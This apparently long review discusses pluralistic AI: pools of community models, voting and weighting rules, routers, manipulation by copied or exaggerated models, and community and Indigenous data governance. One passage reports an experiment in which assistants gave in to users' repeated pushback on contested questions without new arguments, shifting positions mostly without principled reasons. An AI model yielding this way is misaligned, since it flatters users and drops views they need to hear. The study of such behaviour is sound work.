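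The test is lenient because a sentence such as "this is a difficult decision" follows from almost any thoughtful comment. A comment can therefore count as reflected even when the answer omits its one distinctive point. If the assistant uses 51.2% of comments, the view that appears in 20% of a model's comments has about a 10% chance of reaching the answer. This assumes that the assistant keeps the view whenever it uses any part of the comment.

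The assistants also added material of their own. On average, 33.8% of the sentences in their answers did not follow from any of the comments. The stronger assistants, Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT, reflected more of the comments but also added more material. Additions can be valuable, as in the example of the injured animal, but a reader cannot tell whether a sentence about a religious minority came from that minority's texts or from the assistant's generalizations about such people.

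### Countries that the pool does not cover

*Modular Pluralism* uses no summary when it predicts survey results, but a view can still be missing from the pool of community models. The default models were trained mostly on texts about the United States and the West, and the results for individual countries show the effect. The figures are Jensen–Shannon distances from each country's survey answers, so lower is better.

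| Assistant | US, alone | US, with pool | Nigeria, alone | Nigeria, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, before post-training | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B, after post-training | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| ChatGPT, before post-training | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 |
| ChatGPT, after post-training | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

For the United States, the pool cut the distance by 22–29% every time. For Nigeria, the results ranged from a 24% cut to an 8% increase. The increase came with Llama 2 13B before post-training, where a prompt that named the country and asked for diverse perspectives gave a distance of 0.260, lower than the pool's 0.296. Part of ChatGPT's large improvement for Nigeria probably occurred only because averaging makes answers less confident.

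The researchers then added one model at a time to the default six. A model trained on African cultural norms cut the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average, and one trained on Asian norms cut it for Japan and India by 5.2%. Results for unrelated countries held steady, which suggests that the improvement came from relevant content and not just from having a seventh comment. The gains are small, since a 6.7% cut would reduce a distance of 0.30 to 0.28, but with equal weights the new model contributed only one seventh of the average.

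With ChatGPT, adding every continent's model at once raised value coverage from 29.0% to 37.8% and lowered the average distance across countries from 0.316 to 0.300. But it also raised the error in answering for American groups from 0.346 to 0.470, presumably because the larger pool gave the assistant more unsuitable comments to choose from. An operator who adds a community therefore has to check whether the existing ones are still served as well as before.

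### Why a mention is not enough

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant about autopsies, and the answer includes the sentence "Some families may object for religious reasons." The answer mentions the minority's view but doesn't explain the specific objections, so the hospital learns almost nothing it can use. One family may object because an autopsy delays the burial, and a faster procedure could satisfy them. Another may object to any cutting of the body but might accept a scan. A third may accept an autopsy if it could save somebody else's life.

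Models also confuse reasons more easily than sides. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 short arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate site, and had GPT-4o expand each one in the style of a Reddit post. Other models then had to match an expanded version to the original from a list of arguments for and against.

| | Chose the correct side | Chose the correct argument |
|---|---|---|
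| People | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 83.6% |
| A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 66.0% |

In one case, a post defended trophy hunting because it pays for conservation, but also mentioned money for local people, so it was easy to confuse with a separate argument about benefits to local communities. Some of these errors are understandable, since the expanded versions add details that overlap with similar arguments. An assistant that summarises six comments faces the same difficulty. If it merges two arguments because they support the same side, one community's reason can replace another's in the summary.

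An assistant could also mistake a community's concession for its position when a comment weighs both sides. Nie and colleagues asked 12 models whether paragraphs were mainly for or against a proposal. All 12 misjudged the same 34 paragraphs, and 20 of these conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Many of the comments in *Modular Pluralism*'s examples weigh both sides in this way.

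### One blended answer or several voices?

An answer can include every view without showing who disagrees with whom. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that disagreement has to stay visible within each conversation. An assistant that adapts to each user may express a wide range of views across all its conversations, while each user sees only their own view.

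A small experiment illustrates this. In 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user took a position on a contested question and then insisted on it without offering any new argument. Claude shifted towards the user 73.2% of the time, and human coders found a principled reason for only 18.4% of its revisions. In 100 conversations with GPT-4o, the model shifted 81.4% of the time, and coders found a principled reason for 11.2% of its revisions. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and the coders treated unclear cases as giving in, which lowers the share of revisions counted as principled. Both models have since been superseded. Even so, an assistant may include a minority's view in its first answer and then drop it when the user pushes back.

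The alternative is to present each view separately. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, propose showing several labelled personas at once instead of a single assistant. They warn that the usual chat window can reduce a pluralistic model's output to a single voice. In a system like *Modular Pluralism*, the community models write their comments before the assistant answers, so the operator could display each comment under its model's name. Users would see the disagreement, and members of a community could check what its model had written. This would also save the computation the assistant uses to read the comments.

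People ask an assistant a question because they want an answer, and if they got six comments instead, they would have to do the summarising. Six comments of 200 tokens come to about 900 words, compared with 225 for one reply of 300 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that single-voice assistants succeed partly because they take so little effort to use. Several voices could tire users, who might also learn to ignore a persona whose objections they can predict. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a badly balanced set of voices could influence a user more than one biased assistant.

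A comment labeled with the name of a religion seems to carry the authority of the whole faith, although it may be one random sample from a model trained on a few thousand forum posts. Whether anyone has the right to grant that label is a question of governance. Displaying comments separately prevents only the losses of the last stage. If a community model has learned a stereotype, showing its comment in full makes the stereotype more prominent than a summary would.

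For everyday questions, a compromise looks more practical than either extreme. The assistant could give a short answer that names the main disagreement and attributes each side's reasons, with a link to the original comments. Ghosh and colleagues include a similar layout among their options, with one main voice and dissent available on demand. But they point out that researchers have mostly judged pluralistic systems by automatic scores and expert ratings, and they call for direct comparisons with single-voice assistants. Until someone runs these comparisons with ordinary users, we can only guess which layout would help people better understand a minority's view.

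## How should contributions be selected and weighted?

A community model can represent its members perfectly and still have little or no effect on the assistant. The operator may refuse to admit it to the pool, the software may never select it, or its weight in the final average may be tiny. Admission, selection and weighting each need their own rule.

### Which models get into the pool?

An operator could reasonably admit factual specialists by benchmark score, since a medical model that fails a medical exam has little to offer. A community model's score, however, depends on whether the benchmark covers that community. Feng and colleagues point out that the leaders of the best-known leaderboards would rank below multilingual models on tests that include less common languages and dialects. Similarly, a good Kalamang model would probably score too low on a general benchmark to be admitted.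 It would be fairer to measure how much a model improves the existing pool on questions about its own community, but somebody from that community has to write the questions.

Users could also vote. Suppose the pool has room for five models, and 100 users each approve as many candidates as they like. Sixty users approve the same five models from one tradition, and the other forty approve five from another. If the most approved models win, the sixty users' choices fill every place. Under *proportional representation*, the forty would instead get about two of the five places. This idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

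Proportional approval voting achieves this by counting a user's vote as a half once a model they voted for is in the pool, a third once two are, and so on. The sixty win the first place by 60 to 40, the forty win the second by 40 to 30, and the sixty win the third by 30 to 20. The groups then tie at 20 and take one place each. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using rules that elect several winners to choose answers for a combined reply, so the same method could select comments. A community of five users would still get nothing, because its fair share is a quarter of a place.

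### Which models does the software consult?

Consulting every model takes more computation as the pool grows, so either the assistant or the user has to choose among them. If the assistant chooses, it may not detect that it needs help, as happened with Codex. If the user chooses, she gets the perspective she asked for, but she has to know that the model exists, and her choice may reveal her religion or politics. Leaving the choice to users also doesn't help those who don't realise that communities disagree about their question.

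The usual alternative is a trained router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes a prominent one, RouteLLM, which predicts whether the stronger of two models would give the preferred answer to a query. It was trained on 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors judge pairs of answers. *Meta-Router* (2025) warns that ratings like these can be biased in specialist fields such as healthcare.

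Ratings can also shut out a minority without any error by the router. Suppose the router must choose between a general model and a religious minority's model for questions about mourning. Outsiders make up 90% of the raters and prefer the minority model's answer 30% of the time. Members make up the other 10% and prefer it 90% of the time. Its overall win rate is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A router that picks the model more likely to win will send every question about mourning to the general model, so members will get the answer they would reject nine times out of ten. CuMA's results suggest that giving the router information about who is asking would help members who are willing to identify themselves. But it would not help an outsider who wants to know what the minority believes, because outside raters reward answers they like, whether or not those answers are faithful to the minority's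 beliefs.

Further training can make this permanent. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, warns that routers that learn from users' feedback can entrench early biases. Once the minority's model receives no questions, it gets no new ratings, so the router has no way to detect improvements the community makes to it. An operator could prevent this by sending a small random share of questions to every model. Routers that don't keep learning can also be biased towards certain models. *RouterEval* (2025) found that several methods favoured strong models, and in the extreme case a router sends every question to the model that performed best in its training data.

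Cruder routers can disadvantage people because of how they write. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) tested a router that treats short queries as easy. Non-standard phrasing is often shorter because it omits small grammatical words, so the router sent it to weaker models more often than standard phrasing with the same meaning. The routing itself had no significant effect on answer quality on the benchmark used, so the harm is still hypothetical.

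An operator can at least check for such patterns. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that a good average can hide losses for some groups, and reports routing frequency and performance separately for task categories fixed in advance. An operator of a pool of community models could similarly publish how often the router consults each model and how each community's members rate the answers they get.

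### How much should each community count?

In the earlier averaging example, the three communities had "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and population shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose the question is whether families should be able to refuse an autopsy on religious grounds, and that it matters ten times as much to each member of the third community as to anyone else. The averaging formula then gives three quite different results.

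| Weighting | Weights | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.36 |
| Equal for each community | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.53 |
| By population and stake | 0.316, 0.158, 0.526 | 0.62 |

Weighting by population counts every person equally. It is the natural choice when the assistant reports what the public thinks, because the sizes of the groups are then a matter of fact. However, giving each group equal weight did best overall in survey predictions by Wu and colleagues, by less than 0.01. When the assistant gives advice, a small community loses under population weights on every question where it disagrees with the majority.

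Weighting communities equally treats each one as a viewpoint worth including. This suits an Overton answer, since an argument doesn't get better when more people hold it. Equal weights are harder to defend for settling a question, because each member of the smallest community here counts six times as much as a member of the largest. The result also depends on how the communities are divided. Replacing one Christian model in a pool of three with separate Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant models would raise the Christian share from a third to three fifths.

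Weighting by stake assumes that people should have more say over what affects them more. In the autopsy example, this seems fair to the grieving families. But opponents could reply that an undetected murder affects everyone, and every group has a reason to claim that its stakes are high.

A more limited approach is to step in only when a group would suffer badly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out the mathematics of such harm floors. They measure each person's benefit against a model that chooses at random. The best model that respects the floors maximises

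Σ (w_n + η_n) U_n,

where U_n is person n's benefit, w_n is the person's ordinary weight, and η_n is an extra weight. The extra weight is zero unless person n would otherwise fall below the floor.

Suppose 90% of people mildly prefer answer A to answer B, by 1 point each, and 10% strongly prefer B, by 5 points each. The total favours A, so the model always gives A, which leaves each member of the minority 2.5 points worse off than random choice would. If the floor limits that loss to 1 point, the model can give A at most 70% of the time. This is equivalent to raising the minority's weight from 0.10 to 0.18, where the two sides balance. The population's average gain over random choice falls from 0.20 to 0.08 points.

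Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how such floors would affect 2,387 people in the Community Alignment data. Without floors, some people were worse off than under random choice. Stricter floors protected these people but lowered the average benefit, and accommodating a few people's preferences caused most of that loss. The calculation used recorded choices and a simplified model of preferences, not a deployed assistant. The researchers acknowledge that whoever sets the floors gains considerable power.

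### What if one group submits three models?

Return to equal weights, which gave 0.53. If the first community submits two more copies of its model, the average becomes

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.40.

The "yes" majority has become a "no" majority, although nobody has changed their mind. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no one can gain by taking part under several names, and a plain average isn't. Copies can also arise without bad intent, since three universities might each build a model of the same community.

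The simplest fix is to average within each community first and then across communities, as Wu and colleagues do with their generated opinions. This restores the original value of 0.53. But the operator has to know which models come from the same community, and a group that wants more weight can register copies of its model as new communities.

Software could instead look for models that behave alike. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents a weighting method in which near-duplicates share weight, while models far from them keep roughly the weight they had. Its main application is sets of benchmark tasks, but the mathematics applies to any items with a measurable distance between them.

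A perfect version is impossible. Suppose one model stands apart from three nearly identical ones, so it should get half the weight and the three should share the other half. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as copies and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. If all three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore move a model's weight from 1/4 to 1/6. Berriaud and Wattenhofer avoid such jumps by relaxing the requirement that copies together keep exactly the original's weight. They also let the operator choose how to measure the distance between models, so the operator must decide, for example, whether two models are alike if they agree on abortion for different reasons.

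Similarity is also poor evidence of copying. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that it is generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether they come from one source or from several that agree. In tests with synthetic documents, a method that counted sources by grouping similar reports responded mostly to wording. Its average count shifted by 1.4 when the reports were made to look more or less alike, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold. A community could therefore disguise its copies by varying their style, and two communities that had independently reached the same view might have to share one vote.

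Treating copies as independent evidence also makes a system overconfident. When Bara raised the number of reports on one source from 1 to 32 and combined them as if they were independent, the share of cases in which the true value fell within the system's stated range dropped from 94% to 26%. Errors in repeated readings by the same model had an estimated correlation of 0.72. Community models built from the same starting model may also repeat its mistakes on factual questions, even if every contributor is honest. An operator therefore needs records of who trained each model, on which texts and from which starting model.

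### What if the copies are answers?

When the assistant chooses one comment from several, the comments are more like election candidates than votes, so the relevant criterion is *independence of clones*, under which adding a near-copy of one option should not change whether another option wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices.

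Under the Borda rule, each rater gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so adding a near-copy of an option can help the original win. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer comment A to comment B, so A wins. Then someone adds B′, a paraphrase of B that every rater likes slightly less than B. A's supporters rank the comments A, B, B′, and B's supporters rank them B, B′, A. A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points and B gets 55 + 45 × 2 = 145, so B now wins.

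Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, ordinary training on pairwise ratings ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. They add that the Borda count can favour bland answers that nobody much dislikes over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A comment that faithfully expresses a minority's view may well be one of those distinctive answers.

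Halpern and colleagues describe two remedies. One gives answers in crowded regions less weight during training, although Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that nearly identical answers can then get very different weights. The other, the *maximal lottery*, compares pairs of answers by majority vote. If one answer beats every other, the lottery chooses it, so it would still pick A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses among them at random. Near-copies of an answer can distort the lottery, however close they are, although exact copies cannot.

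*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes a jury of small models that vote on an assistant's possible answers. Each model is trained to predict one person's ratings. In a preliminary test with partly simulated raters, changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome, particularly when the models disagreed.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose the three equally weighted communities favor probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and each wants the final probability to be as close as possible to its own. If all three models represent their communities honestly, the average is 0.53. If the first community retrains its model on its most one-sided texts, so that the assistant gives a probability of 0 after reading its comment, the average falls to 0.47. The third can respond by pushing its own figure to 1, which raises the average to 0.50. The final probability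 is then only 0.03 below the honest average, but two of the three models now misrepresent their communities to anyone who reads their comments.

Taking the median, or middle value, removes this incentive. With honest reports, the median is 0.5, and the first community cannot lower it by reporting 0 instead of 0.2. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is *strategy-proof* here, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, as long as each participant only wants the result to be close to their own view. But the third community has no more influence at 0.9 than at 0.51. The median is also more vulnerable to copies than the average in this example, because two extra copies of the first model lower the median from 0.5 to 0.2.

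Another strategy-proof rule is to draw one community at random for each query and let its model answer. A community gains nothing by exaggerating, because its model provides the whole answer when drawn and has no effect otherwise. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this works if the operator fixes the weights before seeing what participants report. Over many queries, a community with 10% of the weight provides 10% of the answers. However, a single user sees only one view, chosen by chance.

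A random draw also ignores how strongly people feel. If 90% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 10% prefer B by 20 points, B gives the larger total benefit, but the draw produces A nine times out of ten. The loss of total benefit has no limit in principle, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it was fairly limited in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

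Communities can also manipulate the result by pretending to dislike something. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits a pool of two communities. Say the first cares only about short answers and the second only about references to religious law. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on religious law. If both communities report honestly, A wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first claims to dislike references to religious law as much as the second likes them, those preferences cancel, and B, the shorter answer, wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

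Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one participant who lies about their preferences can ruin the result for everyone. They also prove that a strategy-proof method, which gives no one a reason to lie, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit with k participants. This is because, without further assumptions, such a method must either let one fixed participant decide or choose between two fixed answers. Their compromise estimates each participant's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality of an answer, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Four times as many comparisons between answers roughly halve the upper limit on what a participant can gain by lying. The method assumes that the assistant can adjust each quality independently, which is doubtful for brevity and religious detail.

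The table compares the simple rules, assuming the operator has fixed each community's weight. Without fixed weights, extra copies of a model would increase its community's influence under all of these rules.

| Rule | Can a copied answer change which other answer wins? | Does a community's influence match its weight? | Can misreporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Yes | No | Yes |
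| Borda | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Only if the copy is inexact | No | Yes |
| Random draw of a community | No | Yes, over many queries | No |
| Average of probabilities | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Median of probabilities | Does not apply | No | No |

The evidence for the strategy-proof rules consists of proofs and calculations on existing data. Neither study let real communities see the rule, retrain their models and try to manipulate it.

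### Should contributors be paid?

Training a model takes money and work, and small communities often have little of either to spare. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets*, propose a market in which a broker sells the combined service of several owners' models. After the broker takes a fee and covers running costs, model i receives a share of the remaining revenue proportional to

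w_i · exp(−λ c_i),

where w_i is the average weight the router gives the model, c_i is its running cost, and λ sets how strongly the rule penalises expensive models. The formula is exact when a model costs the same to run on every query.

Suppose $100 remains and the router's average weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the models cost the same to run, their owners get $60, $30 and $10. If the costs are instead 1, 1 and 2, and λ is 1, the third owner's payment falls to about $4. A model the router never uses earns nothing, so if training leads the router to stop using a minority's model, that minority also loses its payment. An operator that wants small communities to take part could pay a fixed fee for keeping a model available, whatever its traffic.

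The market's router achieved the best balance of accuracy and cost on all 15 standard datasets of tables and images. Each test combined four models that the researchers had trained themselves, none of which was a language model. The experiments involved no real payments, so they cannot show how contributors would respond to them.

Copied models are likely to be a problem here too. If three equally used models split $100, each owner gets about $33. An owner who adds two copies of their model could collect $60 if the router treats all five models alike. Bara describes related work by Burnat and Davidson (2026) on crediting the sources of training data. Their method groups contributions by evidence of where they came from and credits the groups instead of individual accounts.

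## Who should control the models and speak for the community?

Rules for selecting, weighting and paying for community models assume that whoever submits a model has the right to represent the community. Researchers have mostly not addressed who has that right. The political models in *Modular Pluralism*, for example, came from a research team that used news and Reddit posts, not from the people whose outlook the models were supposed to express.

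A small church could have two models. A university lab trains one on posts that members left on a public forum. The church's assembly commissions the other, lets members test its comments and keeps the right to withdraw it. The two models might write such similar comments that the usual tests of accuracy and coverage could not tell them apart. But if a comment gets the church's funeral customs wrong, members can only ask the lab for a correction, whereas they can order one for their own model or take it out of the pool.

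*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing scheme that would class the lab's model as "participation as work", because the developer uses people's data without consent or payment. A one-off focus group would be consultation. In "participation as justice", the community has a lasting relationship with the builders and helps decide whether to build the model at all. Most language models rely on participation as work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people don't know that their posts are in training data.

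The lab can reasonably argue that the posts are public, and that journalists and historians describe groups without asking them. A strict rule about permission would also prevent communities with no organisation from having a model. But describing a group is different from answering in its name. Much of the conflict would disappear if the operator labelled the first model "trained on posts from this forum" instead of "the church's view".

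### Who can say yes, and what happens to dissenters?

A tribal council, a church assembly or a union can authorise a model, but low-income Americans have no such body. A good survey can measure what they think, but nobody in the sample has the authority to consent for the rest of the group. An operator can still offer a model of such a group, as long as users know that it is a statistical estimate of the group's views.

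Even a recognised body may disagree with its members. Bishops and ordinary churchgoers, for example, can hold different views on contraception, and both views are authentic. The operator could admit a separately named model from each group and split one community's weight between them. This becomes unwieldy if the groups disagree on every question, so a community that wants a single model needs a rule for handling dissent.

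Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used one such rule when they asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. It then scores each statement s by its *group-aware consensus*,

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies the estimated chance of agreement in every group g. Suppose that 900 of a community's 1,000 members form one group, in which 95% agree with a statement, and 100 form another, in which 50% agree. Overall support is 90.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The lowest score that got into the American principles was 0.723, so the statement would fail.

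The rule lets a minority block a statement but does not help it pass one of its own. It also protects only the groups that the software finds. The software found two in the American vote, and dissenters too few to form a third would only have lowered the average agreement in one of those two. More groups also lower the score. With 90% agreement in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four.

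A consensus rule also removes subjects that divide people. The Americans' final list left out both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. That may be sensible for a chatbot's general rules, but a community model is most useful on contested questions. If its principles don't mention them, the assistant will fall back on its own training. It would be better to keep the contested statements and record how support for them was divided.

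### Can a community refuse?

Suresh and colleagues want communities to be able to decide that a general model is the wrong tool for a task. A community can refuse to contribute a model to a pool, but the assistant will still answer questions about that community from whatever it learned in training. Refusal would have more effect if the operator had to tell users that the community had declined to take part, and could not present the answer as the community's own view.

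Individual members may also want to withdraw their texts. If a model was trained on those texts, the operator may have to retrain it without them. Suresh and colleagues point to an alternative called SILO, which keeps sensitive texts in a separate store. The model retrieves text from the store when it answers but is never trained on it, so a person can remove a text at any time.

### Authority over Indigenous data

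Indigenous peoples have done more than AI researchers to work out these questions in practice. They start from the principle that a people, and not only each person in it, has rights over data about its members, lands and knowledge. According to ELOKA, participants at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018 drafted the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds consideration of the people the data describe and the purpose for which the data are used.

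An operator cannot satisfy CARE alone. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls it a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist, which makes an outside user answerable to specific rights-holders. So an operator must find out which body's rules apply to a pool before training anything. The alliance also applies CARE to data already collected, which would cover models trained on old archives.

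Te Hiku Media in New Zealand is an example of such control set out in a contract. The iwi (tribes) of the far north set up this charity more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language. It has ties to five iwi and, according to Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Paetukutuku Webinar Series* (2023), regards itself as the guardian of its language data rather than the owner. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that it has refused companies' offers to buy its recordings.

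Te Hiku built its own language tools, including an app that teaches pronunciation, and lets others use the technology behind it through an API called Papa Reo. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the API for surveillance or tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, guardianship of the data a user sends through the API, and of any models derived from it, stays with the user's side, which may choose to share the data to improve the service.

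Two of these terms would suit a pool. A community could forbid the assistant's owner to collect its model's comments as training data, since the owner could otherwise train the assistant to imitate them and then drop the model. The community could also let the assistant consult the model on the community's own server, so that it could withdraw by switching the model off. Māori organisations are building some of the infrastructure for this. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports on a decentralised storage network independent of New Zealand's government.

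Other language communities have chosen openness. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) released its model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, under the Apache 2.0 licence so that it would stay accessible and editable for future generations. That licence lets any company build the model into a product without asking. Te Hiku objects that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening everything would mainly help people who already have those resources. Both positions are reasonable, but only restriction can be reversed later, because a community can't recall copies of an open model.

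Te Hiku's licence agreement binds only those who sign it, so it can't be enforced against a company that copied recordings from elsewhere. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and that enforceable intellectual property rights are lacking. She concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence.

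Companies can adopt the language of community control without giving communities control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) criticises companies that present models for smaller languages as cultural preservation while relying on extractive work by data annotators. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig warned against handing data to companies that "don't care about us", as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Payment addresses part of this concern, and Mozilla Data Collective now lets communities charge for their data, according to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026). But a community that sells its recordings outright gives up control over them.

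### A layer between the general model and its uses

Few communities have an organisation like Te Hiku, and it would be wasteful for every clinic or school to negotiate separately with an AI company. Suresh and colleagues propose sharing the work through a layer between the general model, which they call the *foundation*, and a particular application, the *surface*. In this middle layer, the *subfloor*, an organisation such as a nonprofit, a union or a local government would hold shared models, data, audits and rules for one domain.

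Their argument begins with a "participatory ceiling", a limit on what the public can achieve at the level of foundation models. One cause is that the companies have little incentive to share control, and the other is that a model meant for every purpose gives people nothing specific to discuss. A teacher knows a great deal about what a tutoring program would do to her class, but she can only guess at the consequences of a chatbot valuing "being respectful" over "conveying clear intentions".

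Suresh and colleagues worked through three hypothetical cases with domain experts. In the first, clinics want software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into notes. Patient organisations pool recordings of the dialects and accents in their communities and use them to tune a shared speech model. They also decide what to audit. One might flag the care of Black mothers, and another the mental health of Asian-American immigrants. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether it wants the tool, without having to collect the data or repeat the audit.

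In the second case, a single journalist cannot make an AI company pay for articles, but a media union could assemble a licensed collection, demand the removal of its members' work from existing training data and negotiate for all of them. In the third, banks keep their fraud detection secret, so the subfloor consists mainly of hotlines, spot checks with customers and working groups that look for patterns in refused payments.

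A pool of community models would fit the first case well. A federation of patient groups could hold the healthcare pool, decide which bodies may speak for whom, and offer the pool to hospitals. A pool fits a general consumer assistant less well, because a user may ask about an autopsy and then a recipe, so no single domain's organisation is in charge of the conversation. Suresh and colleagues warn that a subfloor with too broad a remit, such as representing the English language, would recreate the concentration of power it was meant to reduce.

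The work would fall on people who often have little time for it. The proposal doesn't solve this, and somebody has to pay for the meetings, recordings and audits. Community control also doesn't guarantee good intentions, since an abusive group could use the same shared tools.

### Participation without power

A company could connect fifty community models to its assistant and publish a page about inclusion, yet still make every decision itself, including when the assistant uses the models, how much of their output to keep and when to end the arrangement.

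Suresh and colleagues looked for this problem in existing projects that gather public input, sorting them by whether people are only consulted, take part in discussions, collaborate on the design or own the process. Projects that asked people to rate a chatbot's answers, vote on its rules or test it for weaknesses mostly reached only the first two levels. Participants could influence how a model behaved, but not whether the company built it, what data went into it or where it was used.

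*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes a *legibility trap* in how institutions record participation. An institution has to record participation to prove that it took place, but its forms have room for attendance, themes and suggestions, and not for a demand that the system not be deployed. The institution can therefore show truthfully that it listened, while its records omit the objections that would have constrained it most. This implies that better documentation alone could make matters worse.

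One study examined 22 documents about three American public systems. Allegheny County's tool for scoring the risk of child maltreatment took shape during procurement and design, before any community engagement began. Detroit's police surveillance programme, Project Green Light, went through a fully documented process that changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who organised against the city's facial recognition for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland did better through an ordinance that gave the community a legal role in the purchase of surveillance technology, though its own organisers saw a loophole in the exception for "exigent circumstances".

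Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for contrast, so the study does not show how common the trap is. None of the systems was a language model, but a pool could fall into the same trap. Its operator could report the number of communities, models and consultations each month and leave out the communities that said no.

One reply is that advice can improve a system without binding anybody. That is true, but it defends consultation rather than the claim that communities are in control. Another is to give participation legal force, but Pandey and Saxena answer that officials would still have to document and verify it, so the same filter would apply. Suresh and colleagues are more hopeful about organisations that together represent a large part of an industry, because a company would find them harder to ignore.

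The history of participatory design supports that last reply. It began in Scandinavia as a way for workers to gain power over the technology they used. In the UTOPIA project, as Pandey and Saxena recount, trade unions backed a legal agreement. The unions' authority did not depend on the employer. Communities will rarely gain this kind of leverage from the quality of their models alone. A trained advisor added only 1.6 points to GPT-5's Kalamang translations, and a company is unlikely to change its policy to keep a gain of that size. A community has a stronger position if it controls texts that the company cannot get elsewhere, or if it belongs to a federation whose hospitals or schools are paying customers.

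### What has been tried

In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI, published the results of an experiment with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were hateful, unclear or technically impossible. They then took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used to train Claude.

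About half the concepts in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, did equally well in language and maths, and seemed just as helpful to users. On political surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives.

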